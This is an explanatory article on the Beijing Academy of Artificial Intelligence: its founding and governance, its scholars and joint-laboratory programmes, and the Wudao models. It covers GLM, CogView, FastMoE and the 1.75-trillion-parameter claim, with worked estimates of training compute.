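# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, from the Wudao models to the US Entity List

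## How BAAI was set up, 2018–2020

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese) is a non-profit research institute in Beijing. It trains AI models, releases models and software for others to use, and runs the BAAI Conference, an annual international event. The Beijing city government and China's science ministry launched it in November 2018. It drew attention abroad in June 2021 with Wudao 2.0, then the largest AI model by one common measure of size. It did so again on 25 March 2025, when the United States added it to the Entity List, alleging military work. Exports of US-controlled items to parties on the list need a licence.

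In its first two years, BAAI mainly gave money and freedom to scientists who worked elsewhere, and early doubters questioned what it added to those scientists' work. Its founders did not design it to lead the development of the most capable AI systems.

### The launch under the Zhiyuan Action Plan

China's State Council, the national cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Such plans set goals and leave most of the concrete steps to ministries and local governments. Beijing responded with the Beijing Zhiyuan Action Plan, which the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology announced together with BAAI on 14 November 2018. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, witnessed the founding at a technology-transfer convention.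 Xu Qiang, director of the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, attended the unveiling with them. Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, became BAAI's first dean.

The plan's content is known mainly from what officials said about it. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile of the plan and the institute, found no major public document behind the plan and took its outline from Xu. There were four tasks: to build an open-source platform in Beijing on public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure; to set up a high-level joint laboratory for basic questions, including ethics; to find, gather and train elite researchers; and to make the city a global hub through cooperation and international summits. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), published the day after the launch, reports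 that Xu named much the same tasks and that BAAI was to build the open platform. Neither version mentions training a large model or gives a target that anyone could later check. DigiChina remarked that without stated goals it would be difficult to tell whether the plan had worked.

Accounts differ on who founded BAAI. A 2021 Beijing Daily article credits the science commission and Haidian, the district where much of Beijing's technology industry is based. ChinAI (2019), a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, then an Oxford doctoral student who translated Chinese writing on AI, names the same two and adds the ministry as a supporter. BAAI's own recruiting text calls leading AI companies, universities and research institutes "founding members". DigiChina lists eight of them: Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping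 and Xiaomi.

These versions are compatible because the backers contributed different things. The commission, a department of the city government, supplied the money. The news site Huanqiu (2019) reported that its deputy director, Zhang Guanglian, told an event in April 2019 that the commission's funding for 2018 and 2019 totalled 340 million yuan, then about 51 million US dollars. Haidian provided office space and help under its policies for attracting skilled people. The universities and companies brought scientists and reputation. The ministry gave guidance and national standing, but in April 2019 the city was still hoping for its money. Zhang said the city would seek the ministry's support to take on major projects under the national AI programme.

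### Legal form and control

BAAI followed two similar institutes in Beijing, one for brain research and one for quantum information. Chinese officials call all three "new-type research and development institutions". The science ministry (科技部) defines such an institution in its guidance, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019), as an independent legal person that mainly does research, innovation and research services, with several kinds of investor, market-style operation and flexible hiring. According to Qianlong.com's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), the city had ten of them by May 2026, which receive long-term funding, give researchers more say over topics and spending, and are assessed by milestones over long periods.

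The label describes a way of working, and under the ministry's guidance a new-type institution may register as a company, a public institution or a "private non-enterprise unit", a Chinese legal form for non-profit bodies that are neither of the other two. BAAI is a private non-enterprise unit, so it must spend any surplus mainly on running the institute and its research, and its funders may not take dividends. The brain institute, by contrast, is an unusual public institution, with no staffing quota, administrative rank or state budget for personnel.

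Civil servants also may not sit on the board of a private non-enterprise unit, so BAAI has a separate strategic guidance committee, according to 许, 丁 and 刘 (2025) in *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系*, an article on what research institutes can borrow from company management. The committee considers development strategy, large allocations of resources, the transfer of results to industry, and evaluation. An academic committee and an assessment committee work alongside it. In the article's general scheme, the bodies at the strategic level include people from the sponsoring department, from partner universities and companies, and from business. The article does not list members for BAAI.

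The article's first author, Xu Qiang (许强), is apparently the same person who ran the science commission at the launch, since the contact address is at the commission. The article is therefore a founder's account of a design, and weak evidence of how the committee works in practice. It openly describes problems at some new-type institutions: board members do not represent the funders, insiders hold too much control, and boards full of eminent scientists have no time to govern. It does not say whether BAAI is one of these institutions.

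Under the ministry's general guidance, the board chooses the dean, who answers to it and usually serves as legal representative. Board members should in principle come from the funders, industry, the research field and the institution itself. But the guidance dates from September 2019, ten months after Huang took office, and Deng, reporting on the launch, does not mention who chose him. BAAI was then working under rules for new-type institutions that the city had issued in 2018, according to Huanqiu's report on the first BAAI Conference, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

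Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and executive, was chairman of the board by the time of that conference in October 2019. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a conference profile, lists senior posts at Microsoft, the leadership of the software company Kingsoft and later work in venture capital. BAAI also had a scientific advisory committee of seven, led by Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Its members included the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft and Michael Jordan of Berkeley. Huang later moved from dean to chairman of the board. He held that post in June 2026, with Wang Zhongyuan as president, according to 沈's *第八届北京智源大会召开* (2026).

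The ministry's guidance also requires every new-type institution to set up a Communist Party organisation and to ensure Party leadership. This rule applies to BAAI, but neither the guidance nor the article by 许 and colleagues describes BAAI's own Party organisation or shows how much it decides. Neither text reproduces BAAI's charter, which would specify how board members take office.

BAAI's description of itself as a "private non-profit organization" is legally correct but a poor guide to where the institute came from or who can influence it. The city decided to create it, paid for its first two years and has a committee for strategic questions because officials cannot join the board. Under the ministry's general principle, whoever establishes a new-type institution is responsible for it and may close it. Officials have sometimes treated BAAI's work as the city's own. In a list of restrictions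 on applicants for public talent funding posted by China University of Petroleum (2021), BAAI's scholars programme appears among those of the city science commission, next to the city's fund for distinguished young scientists.

### The Zhiyuan Scholars

That programme was the largest thing BAAI did at first. It opened on 17 April 2019 as the Zhiyuan Scholars Plan. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that it would support 100 scientists a year until 2021, up to 300 in total, with more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 dollars) a year for each. BAAI chose people in four grades, from chief scientists through research project managers and established researchers to young scientists. The scholars were part-time members of BAAI, and almost all of them had posts at universities and research institutes.

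The scheme gave recipients more control than an ordinary grant. BAAI tried out a lump-sum system that let scientists decide how to spend the money, and it also let them choose their technical approach. Huang told the launch event that the goal was to find the best people and give them funds to use freely, either on large basic problems in set directions or on open exploration. He later added that scholars could take up any AI project except those on a negative list, which BAAI does not publish, DigiChina reported. Without the list, it is hard to judge how much freedom scholars had.

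Recruitment ran behind plan. BAAI had meant to select 100 scholars in 2019 but had only 69 by the end of October. Of the 65 covered by a breakdown in DigiChina's profile, 47 were established researchers and 18 were younger, and only four worked in the private sector. Huang thought even the younger ones were not young enough. He told the conference that October that Turing and Gödel had done groundbreaking work at 24. In 2021 Beijing Daily counted 94 part-time scholars, under a third of the 300 originally planned, though that figure may leave out people whose terms had already ended.

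The sums were modest, both per person and in total. At 500,000 yuan each, a year of support for 69 scholars comes to about 35 million yuan, roughly a tenth of the 340 million yuan the commission provided for 2018 and 2019. Even the planned 300 scholars would have cost about 150 million yuan a year at that rate. The programme therefore left room in the budget for other work. How much is unclear, because scholars could also receive research funds and data beyond the basic amount, and Zhang Guanglian's announcement gave no breakdown of the total.

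DigiChina described the apparent strategy as "Provide space, provide funding, and let the experts handle the rest". This approach suits theoretical work, in which a good researcher with a few students and no deadline may get further than a managed team. The fields BAAI first chose were mostly of this kind: the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, the structure of intelligent systems and chips, and information retrieval. Huang's list in October 2019 also included natural-language understanding, the field closest to the later language models. Training one very large model calls for a single team, a single budget and a great deal of computing equipment in one place. Dividing money among dozens of independent professors does not provide these by itself.

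### The joint laboratories and Jeffrey Ding's question

BAAI also planned ten joint laboratories with companies or universities, two of which existed by October 2019. The first, with the Beijing computer vision company Megvii, worked on model design and image perception. The second, with the online retailer JD.com, worked on dialogue systems that combine several media.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI vice-dean, explained in April 2019 that everything a joint laboratory produced with BAAI's money and resources would belong to the partner institution that did the work. Huanqiu noted that most joint laboratories in China had other arrangements. In return, the laboratories were to be open to outside researchers and start-ups, offer services through BAAI's data platform, and admit the public on at least 15 days a year.

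The Megvii laboratory's showpiece was Objects365, a dataset for object detection, in which a program must find each object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name it. Programs learn to do this from pictures in which people have already drawn the boxes. Objects365 covered 365 kinds of everyday object, and its first phase had more than 600,000 images with 10 million boxes, about 16 per image. Sun Jian, Megvii's chief scientist, planned to reach 2 million images and 24 million boxes within three years. BAAI presented it as the largest object-detection dataset in the world, and the laboratory built an international competition around it, with a $10,000 prize for the winner of each track.

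When Huang listed the dataset among BAAI's achievements at the October conference, Ding looked up the research paper behind it. He wrote in ChinAI that it was a Megvii paper, with Megvii's chief scientist as supervising author. The acknowledgements listed two established funding schemes, one national and one municipal, and then BAAI. Ding could not see what BAAI had contributed beyond perhaps more money or some power to coordinate. In what he described as a cynical reading, he called it a "PR-based, let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things" contribution. He also asked why Megvii or JD.com would need BAAI for the joint laboratories, when either could set one up with Tsinghua directly.

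The dates support him on Objects365. BAAI and Megvii presented the dataset on the day they unveiled their laboratory, five months after BAAI was founded. Drawing 10 million boxes takes time, so much of the labelling had probably happened before the laboratory formally opened. The ownership rule supports him too, because an institute that gives up all claim to the results is acting as a funder. But the rule also suggests an answer to Ding's second question. A company that works with BAAI gets public money and keeps what it makes, terms that a university partner with its own claims on the results might not match. If the company then publishes a dataset it could have kept private, the public has gained something for the money. This answer depends on whether Megvii would have published Objects365 anyway, which the reports of the launch don't settle.

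Ding limited his doubt to leading technical research. He said he was not questioning BAAI's work on ethics and safety, where its research centre under Zeng Yi had issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. He compared BAAI with the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, founded in 2018 with provincial and municipal backing, which was building a computing system called CloudBrain that gave outside researchers access to large machines. Ding thought this a real contribution, since few universities could buy such machines. Huang's account of BAAI's first year, as Huanqiu reported it, lists scholars, joint laboratories, datasets, an ethics centre and an online community, but no computing cluster.

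A later defence of BAAI points to companies instead of papers. *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校* (2026), a video report by the newspaper Beijing News (新京报), compares BAAI to the Whampoa Military Academy, which trained a generation of Chinese officers in the 1920s. According to the report, BAAI worked on large language models in 2021, incubated companies such as Zhipu, ModelBest and the developer of the Kimi models, and by 2026 had moved on to models of the physical world. The report argues that BAAI should do early research that may bring little reward and leave proven methods to business. If that is right, Ding looked for BAAI's contribution in the wrong place, because an institute that trains people who then leave will rarely be named first on the finished product.

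The argument has some force, but it rests on a visit to BAAI and interviews with its president and chairman, and "incubated" can mean anything from founding a company to having once employed its staff. The argument also concerns work that began after Ding wrote. His reading holds up well for 2019, because the technical results BAAI announced were largely the work of others, which it had partly funded. Beijing Daily's 2021 summary similarly credited BAAI with having "assisted in" more than 1,470 papers. An institute that succeeds by sending its best people and methods to companies may help a country reach the front of the field even if the institute itself does not stay there.

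### How to measure a large model

In 2021 BAAI began announcing large models under its own name, along with claims about their size. A few measures are enough to judge these claims.

A *parameter* is an adjustable number inside a model. Training sets the parameters, which together determine what the model does with an input. A *token* is a piece of text, image or video that the model reads or produces as one unit. In English text, it is often a short word or part of a longer one. A language model trains by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

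*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller operations but is good enough for comparing models.

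GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

Ding gave the speed of the first CloudBrain machine as 100 petaflops, or 10^17 operations a second. At that rate the calculation would take about 36 days. A real run would take much longer, because no machine sustains its rated speed in training, and Ding suspected that CloudBrain was a collection of separate computers, which would slow it further.

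GPT-3 is a *dense model*, which means every token passes through all of its parameters. A *mixture-of-experts model* contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are idle at any step. The formula therefore counts only the parameters used per token. For example, a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model might have 1 trillion parameters, use 20 billion of them for each token, and train on 300 billion tokens. It would have almost six times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its training compute would be 6 × 20 billion × 300 billion, or 3.6 × 10^22 operations, about a ninth of GPT-3's. Idle parameters still take up memory and can store useful knowledge, but the total parameter count is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. Compute is also an imperfect measure of quality, since better data or methods can get more out of the same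 number of operations.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though the developer may still keep the training data and code private. A *frontier model* is among the most generally capable models available at a given time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but would be far from one today.

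## The Wudao models of 2021 and the 1.75-trillion-parameter record

In late 2020 BAAI moved from funding other people's research to organising a large project of its own. Its vice-dean, Tang Jie, had wanted since 2018 to train a model on as much of the world's data as he could gather. He said in a podcast interview, Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), that work officially began around October 2020. OpenAI had published GPT-3 a few months earlier. Tang's project, Wudao, released models in March and June 2021. By BAAI's count, the June release, Wudao 2.0, had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any model announced before it.

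BAAI published very little about the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. BAAI's well-documented results came from much smaller models. Because the larger model used a mixture-of-experts design, its parameter count gives little idea of how much training it had.

### Wudao 1.0 and its four lines

Wudao 1.0 consisted of four research lines, each with its own model. Hecate He's *China's GPT-3?* (2021), an article in the trade publication Synced, credits the work to more than 100 scientists, led by Tang, from Peking University, Tsinghua, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutes.

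Wenyuan was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. BAAI said it performed about as well as GPT-3 on 20 Chinese-language tasks, such as answering questions and correcting grammar. GPT-3 is 67 times larger, but its training text was overwhelmingly English, so Chinese tasks favoured Wenyuan. The article also calls Wenyuan China's largest language model, although Wenhui, released at the same time, was more than four times its size.

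Wenlan, a model with 1 billion parameters, connected pictures with text. The team trained it on 50 million image-text pairs by contrastive learning. In this method, the model turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. Many captions on the web relate only loosely to their pictures, so the team designed Wenlan to learn from such pairs too. BAAI reported that Wenlan scored 5 per cent higher than the winning team on a Chinese captioning test, and that it led UNITER, a widely used image-text model, by 20 per cent on a test of whether a picture supports a given sentence.

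Wensu applied the same kind of training to biology. It adapted BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, to sequences from a 100-gigabyte protein database and to genetic data from human immune cells and drug-resistant bacteria. *China's GPT-3?* repeats BAAI's claim that Wensu led its field but gives no scores. The article also lists under Wensu software called FastMoE, which had little to do with proteins and became the basis of Wudao 2.0.

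Wenhui, the largest of the four at 11.3 billion parameters, influenced later work the most because of its training method.

### Filling in blanks: the GLM method

BERT and GPT were the two best-known designs of the time. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides of them, which suits tasks such as classifying a passage. GPT learns by predicting the next token from the text before it, which suits writing. Tang's team wanted one model that could do both. They called it GLM (General Language Model) and trained it by "autoregressive blank infilling".

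The training program removes one or more stretches of a text and leaves a marker in place of each. The model then generates the missing stretches one token at a time, using all the remaining text, before and after the blank, and whatever it has already filled in. For example, if the program removes "the institute in" from "Beijing set up the institute in November 2018", the model uses "Beijing set up" and "November 2018" to produce "the", then uses all three to produce "institute", and so on. The exercise is close to BERT's when the blanks are short and close to GPT's when there is one long blank at the end of a document.

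GLM beat BERT, GPT and Google's T5 on a wide range of understanding and writing tasks, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), a study of 26 Chinese models by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia. Ding had questioned BAAI's contribution in 2019. The GLM team tested an English version on SuperGLUE, a standard English benchmark, so others could compare it directly with Western models. BAAI also said the rival models had trained on the same volume of data, which makes it more likely that the method explains the gain.

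Two techniques accompanied GLM. P-tuning adapts a model to a task by adjusting a few lists of numbers fed in alongside the text, so nobody has to find the right prompt wording by hand. Inverse prompting generates several candidate answers and keeps the one from which the model can most easily predict the original question. BAAI reported that inverse prompting brought Wenhui close to human performance at writing classical Chinese poems on modern themes.

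### The announcement of 1 June 2021

BAAI presented Wudao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021, less than three months after the first version. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021) reported that Wudao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and had passed the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer, the two comparisons that most coverage repeated. The comparison with Switch Transformer is fair because both are mixture-of-experts models, and Wudao's lead was about 9 per cent. The tenfold difference from GPT-3 means much less because GPT-3 is a dense model.

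To explain why size mattered, Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, compared large models to power stations that turn data into intelligence for every application connected to them. Huang Tiejun told the conference that only the few biggest and best models would end up in commercial use, according to Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*. Du also noticed that senior BAAI people mentioned OpenAI very often.

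The conference demonstrations included Chinese couplets, essays, captions and pictures generated from a description. BAAI also introduced Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" said to write poems and draw. Much of the coverage treated all this as the work of one system. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described a model seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could and more, and said BAAI had trained it "on 1.75 trillion parameters". That phrase confuses the model with its data, since parameters are part of the model and their number doesn't show how much data it was trained on.

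Wudao 2.0 was a series of models, as Ding and Xiao point out. It included new versions of Wenyuan and Wenlan, an image generator called CogView, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. The 1.75-trillion-parameter model was also part of the series, but Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes it.

The training data for the series is also uncertain. BAAI reported a total of 4.9 terabytes of text and images. Analytics India Magazine put the text in both languages at 1.2 terabytes of that. Tang told Eye on AI that the team had more than 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 of English text and 2 of images, which also adds up to 4.9. Ding and Xiao report that WuDaoCorpora, the text collection that BAAI built for the project and released, had 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese and 300 gigabytes of English, drawn from encyclopedias, novels, news and scientific literature.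 The collection was useful in its own right because large Chinese datasets were scarce. But these figures do not show how much of the data any one model trained on, or how many times. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), a survey, lists the details of Wudao's training data as unknown.

### CogView

CogView is the best-documented part of Wudao 2.0. It has 4 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 30 million image-text pairs, using 512 Nvidia V100 chips.

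The model generates pictures the way a language model generates text, one token at a time. A separate network first compresses each picture into a grid of about 1,000 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a text consists of words from a dictionary. The model trains on sequences that combine a caption's tokens with its picture's tokens, and learns to predict the next token. To draw, it starts from a caption and produces picture tokens, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The team generated several pictures for each request, then used the model in reverse to keep the one from which it could best predict the caption, the same idea as inverse prompting.

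Training was unstable at first because it used 16-bit numbers, which save memory but cover a small range. Values that grew too large ruined the run. The team rescaled the calculations most at risk and added an extra normalisation step in each layer to keep values in range. Tang listed both fixes among the project's technical contributions.

CogView's main rival was OpenAI's DALL-E, which had about three times as many parameters. The usual measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. CogView had the best FID on a blurred version of MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, ahead of DALL-E and older image generators. Blurring removes fine detail, so the score mainly reflects whether the broad content of the pictures looked right. The team had to translate the English captions into Chinese, which if anything put CogView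 at a disadvantage. The result is solid, but CogView had less than a four-hundredth of the 1.75 trillion parameters reported in the headlines.

### How FastMoE works

Switch Transformer ran on Google's own chips and software, which outside researchers could not readily use. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) offered an open alternative for ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and for PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers already used. Tang called it the cornerstone of the project when Zeta Alpha interviewed him and Jiaao He, FastMoE's main developer, for *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021).

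Each layer of a standard language model has two parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. FastMoE replaces the feed-forward network with a pool of similar networks, the experts, and distributes them over many machines. A batch of tokens passes through such a layer in five steps:

1. A small network called the gate gives every expert a score for each token. The software chooses the experts with the highest scores, typically two.
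2. Each machine counts how many of its tokens are going to each expert and sends the counts to the other machines. The numbers change at every step, so a machine needs them before it can set aside memory for incoming tokens.
3. Each machine sorts its tokens so that those going to the same expert sit together, and sends them to the machines that hold those experts.
4. Each expert processes all the tokens it has received as one batch.
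5. The results return to the machines that sent the tokens. The software restores the original order and adds up the results for each token, weighted by the gate's scores.

If the gate chooses experts *i* and *j* for a token *x*, the output is

y = score_i × E_i(x) + score_j × E_j(x),

where E_i(x) is what expert *i* makes of the token. The scores appear in the output, so training can adjust the gate along with the experts. When an expert's contribution makes the error worse, training lowers its score for similar tokens.

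The sorting in step 3 matters because GPUs are efficient only when they multiply large blocks of numbers at once. A simple PyTorch version that handled tokens one at a time ran at less than 5 per cent of a GPU's peak speed. This explains the claim in publicity for Wudao 1.0 that FastMoE was 47 times faster than a traditional PyTorch version. Jiaao He told Zeta Alpha that the gain was "up to" 47 times over processing tokens one by one, which is a slow baseline. Tang later said on Eye on AI that FastMoE was much faster than Google's system, but He and colleagues compared it only with another PyTorch program in their experiments.

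Moving tokens between machines was the main bottleneck. On a cluster with one GPU per machine, total speed rose from 10 to 25 trillion operations a second as the team went from two GPUs to eight. But two GPUs had only half the performance of one. If performance here means total speed, eight GPUs were only about a quarter faster than one. They did hold eight times as many experts, which was the purpose of the design.

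The first version also lacked a way to balance the load across experts. A gate can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which overloads the machines holding them while other machines wait. The rarely used experts also get little training. Google's earlier GShard system corrected for this, and Tang said in July 2021, after the Wudao 2.0 launch, that his team was still working on a correction.

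### A worked example with 96 experts

To test the whole system, He and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT model on eight GPUs. Each layer had 96 experts, 12 on each GPU. Each token went to two experts, so the team halved the inner width of each expert to keep the total amount of arithmetic the same as in one ordinary feed-forward network.

The effect on the parameter count can be estimated by assuming that the model represents each token by 1,024 numbers, the width the team used in its speed tests, and ignoring small items such as the gate and the vocabulary.

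| Parameters | Dense model | 96 experts, total | 96 experts, used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | 4.2 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 8.4 million | 402.7 million | 8.4 million |
| All 12 layers | 151 million | 4.88 billion | 151 million |

The mixture-of-experts model has 4.9 billion parameters, 32 times as many as the dense model's 151 million. Each token passes through the same number of parameters in both, so they need the same training compute per token. Doubling the number of experts to 192 would almost double the total parameter count but barely change the compute per token.

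*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) makes the same point in general form. It considers models in which every second layer has experts and each token uses two full-sized ones. For *T* training tokens, *l* layers and width *h*, a dense model needs roughly 96*Tlh*² operations, and the version with experts needs 32*Tlh*² more. (The 96 comes from 12*h*² parameters per layer and 8 operations for each, two more than in the usual rule of thumb because this set-up repeats part of the calculation to save memory.) By this estimate, the experts add about a third to the computation, however many there are.

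The additional parameters did help. The team trained the dense model and the 96-expert model for 70 hours each. The dense model completed about three times as many steps because it did not have to send tokens between machines. Even so, the mixture-of-experts model ended with a lower loss, meaning that it predicted text better. This was a single comparison of small models, but it shows why the design attracted people who wanted more capability from the same computation. Tang told Zeta Alpha, however, that in practice there was no guarantee that adding parameters this way would improve a model.

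Developers have since moved towards reporting both total and active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, counts only the parameters active for each token when it estimates the compute of mixture-of-experts models. When the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released a one-trillion-parameter science model in February 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) stated that the model uses 8 of its 512 experts at a time, or about 22 billion parameters. BAAI's announcement of Wudao 2.0 did not give the number of active parameters.

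### The move to the Sunway supercomputer

Idle parameters need little arithmetic but still take up memory. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and running averages used to set the size of the next correction. A model with 1.75 trillion parameters would therefore need about 28 terabytes before any data was loaded. That would fill about 875 V100 chips with 32 gigabytes each, compared with the 512 V100s that CogView had used.

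Tang's team therefore turned to the New Generation Sunway, a Chinese-built supercomputer. Tang told Eye on AI that the team had trained the largest models there and used ordinary hardware for those with 10 billion or 100 billion parameters. The Sunway is exascale, meaning it can perform at least 10^18 operations a second, but its processors use 14-nanometre technology, which Ding and Xiao call rather dated.

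The software for this work was BaGuaLu, a system by researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed institute in Hangzhou. They published it in April 2022 in a paper whose title mentions "brain scale" models and more than 37 million processor cores. *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, describes four problems they had to solve. They had to divide the model and the data among the machine's processors, store the parameters efficiently, choose which calculations could use less precise numbers, and balance the load across the experts as it changed during training, which was the problem FastMoE had left open.

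The BaGuaLu runs used models with 1.93 trillion, 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters, all larger than the announced Wudao 2.0. By the same 16-byte rule, the largest would need about 2.8 petabytes of memory, as much as 87,000 V100 chips hold. The team compared 174 trillion with the number of synapses in a human brain, which gives an idea of the scale of memory involved but has no bearing on what the model could do.

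Accounts conflict on whether the largest model, with 174 trillion parameters, was trained. Ma and colleagues write in their Chinese abstract that they trained it, but in their English abstract they write that such a model "is proposed". Ding and Xiao describe it as trained in their text, but their table lists BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion parameters and "able to train up to" 174 trillion.

The table is probably closer to the truth. A training step is one round of prediction, error measurement and correction. After a few steps, engineers know that the model fits in memory, that the machines can exchange tokens, and how fast the system runs, but the model is still close to its random starting point. To make it useful, they must repeat the step many thousands of times on fresh data, until the loss has fallen a long way and levels off. Tang described a run of about this size to Eye on AI, saying the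 team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters in June 2021 but had not continued until it converged. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said.

On paper, Tang's team had access to a machine that could train a model as thoroughly as OpenAI had trained GPT-3. GPT-3's training would take less than four days at the machine's rated speed, and about five weeks at a tenth of that speed. Tang said a full run at the largest size would be quite easy but was not urgent, because he wanted to find new algorithms first and to help companies build applications. His team may also have been unable to get weeks of time on a shared national supercomputer.

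### Which model set which record

BAAI said at the launch that Wudao 2.0 had reached or passed the best known results on nine international benchmarks. These included tests of image labelling, image generation and language tasks in which the model was given only a few examples. The rival models included OpenAI's GPT-3, DALL-E and CLIP, Microsoft's Turing-NLG and Google's ALIGN.

The results that reports link to a particular model come from small models. Du credits Wudao's "sub-models" with beating CLIP and ALIGN at matching English captions to pictures, and CogView with beating DALL-E. No published score clearly belongs to the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

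The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker still. Tang told Eye on AI that his team had not run that test because it could not get access to GPT-3, which OpenAI did not offer in China. BAAI could still compare its scores with those OpenAI had published, which is presumably how GPT-3 got on the list. But language models are sensitive to how a question is worded, and Ding and Xiao caution that differences in prompts may make such scores impossible to compare.

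Their study also has estimates of training compute for several Wudao models. The last column sets these against GPT-3's training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyuan 1.0 | 2.6 billion | 6.5 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| Wenlan 1.0 | 1 billion | 7.2 × 10^21 | 2.3% |
| Wenhui 1.0 (GLM) | 11.3 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.04% |
| CogView | 4 billion | 2.68 × 10^22 | 8.5% |
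| Wenlan 2.0 | 5.3 billion | 9.0 × 10^21 | 2.9% |
| Wenyuan 2.0 | 11 billion dense; 198 billion with experts | no estimate | – |
| Largest Wudao 2.0 model | 1.75 trillion | no estimate | – |

The GLM figure looks too low for a model of that size. Dividing it by six times 11.3 billion parameters gives fewer than 2 billion training tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The figure more likely describes a smaller GLM model, since the table in the study gives the parameter count of the largest model in each family. The CogView figure implies about 1.1 trillion tokens, or more than 30 passes through 30 million pictures, which is plausible for an image model. Together the five estimates add up to about a seventh of GPT-3's compute.

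BAAI has not published how many parameters the giant model used for each token or how many tokens it trained on, and estimating its training compute requires both numbers. If the ratio of total to used parameters was 32, as in the 96-expert example, each token used about 54 billion parameters. Training on 300 billion tokens would then have taken around 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's compute. Training the same 1.75-trillion-parameter model on only 10 billion tokens would have taken about 1 per cent of GPT-3's compute.

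A low figure for training compute would not have been unusual. In October 2021 Alibaba broke Wudao's four-month-old record when it announced M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters that it had trained on 512 V100 chips in ten days. Ding and Xiao put the model's training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's.

Ding and Xiao's list of developers is also relevant to the question Ding had raised about BAAI in 2019. It credits Wenlan 1.0 to Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and M6 to Alibaba and Tsinghua, without BAAI, but it includes BAAI as a developer of Wenyuan, GLM and CogView, and as the source of the computing power for Wenyuan 2.0. Much of the staff still came from universities, especially Tsinghua. But since the Objects365 dataset, BAAI had begun to organise the work and supply machines for it, which a university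 group would have struggled to do alone.

### Access, cost and the judgement of outsiders

Tang told Eye on AI that the team had published more than 20 smaller models, which anyone could use through BAAI's website. FastMoE was free under a permissive licence. Tang described the project as open to the whole world, apart from some code that would run only on the supercomputer.

Tang said that the largest model was too big and too expensive for BAAI to host, and that a public service would come later. Partner companies received the model on hard disks instead. He counted more than 30 large companies in the project's association. The full weights were never released publicly, so the central claim about Wudao 2.0 was not independently tested. The copies on disk are some evidence that a usable model existed, since companies would have little reason to take one that had barely begun training. But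 Tang did not say what any of the companies did with it.

Cost is a reasonable explanation. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 3.5 terabytes, and a service has to keep all of it in fast memory even though each token uses only a small part. This design reduces the computation needed for training but makes a model hard to serve, especially for an institute with few paying customers.

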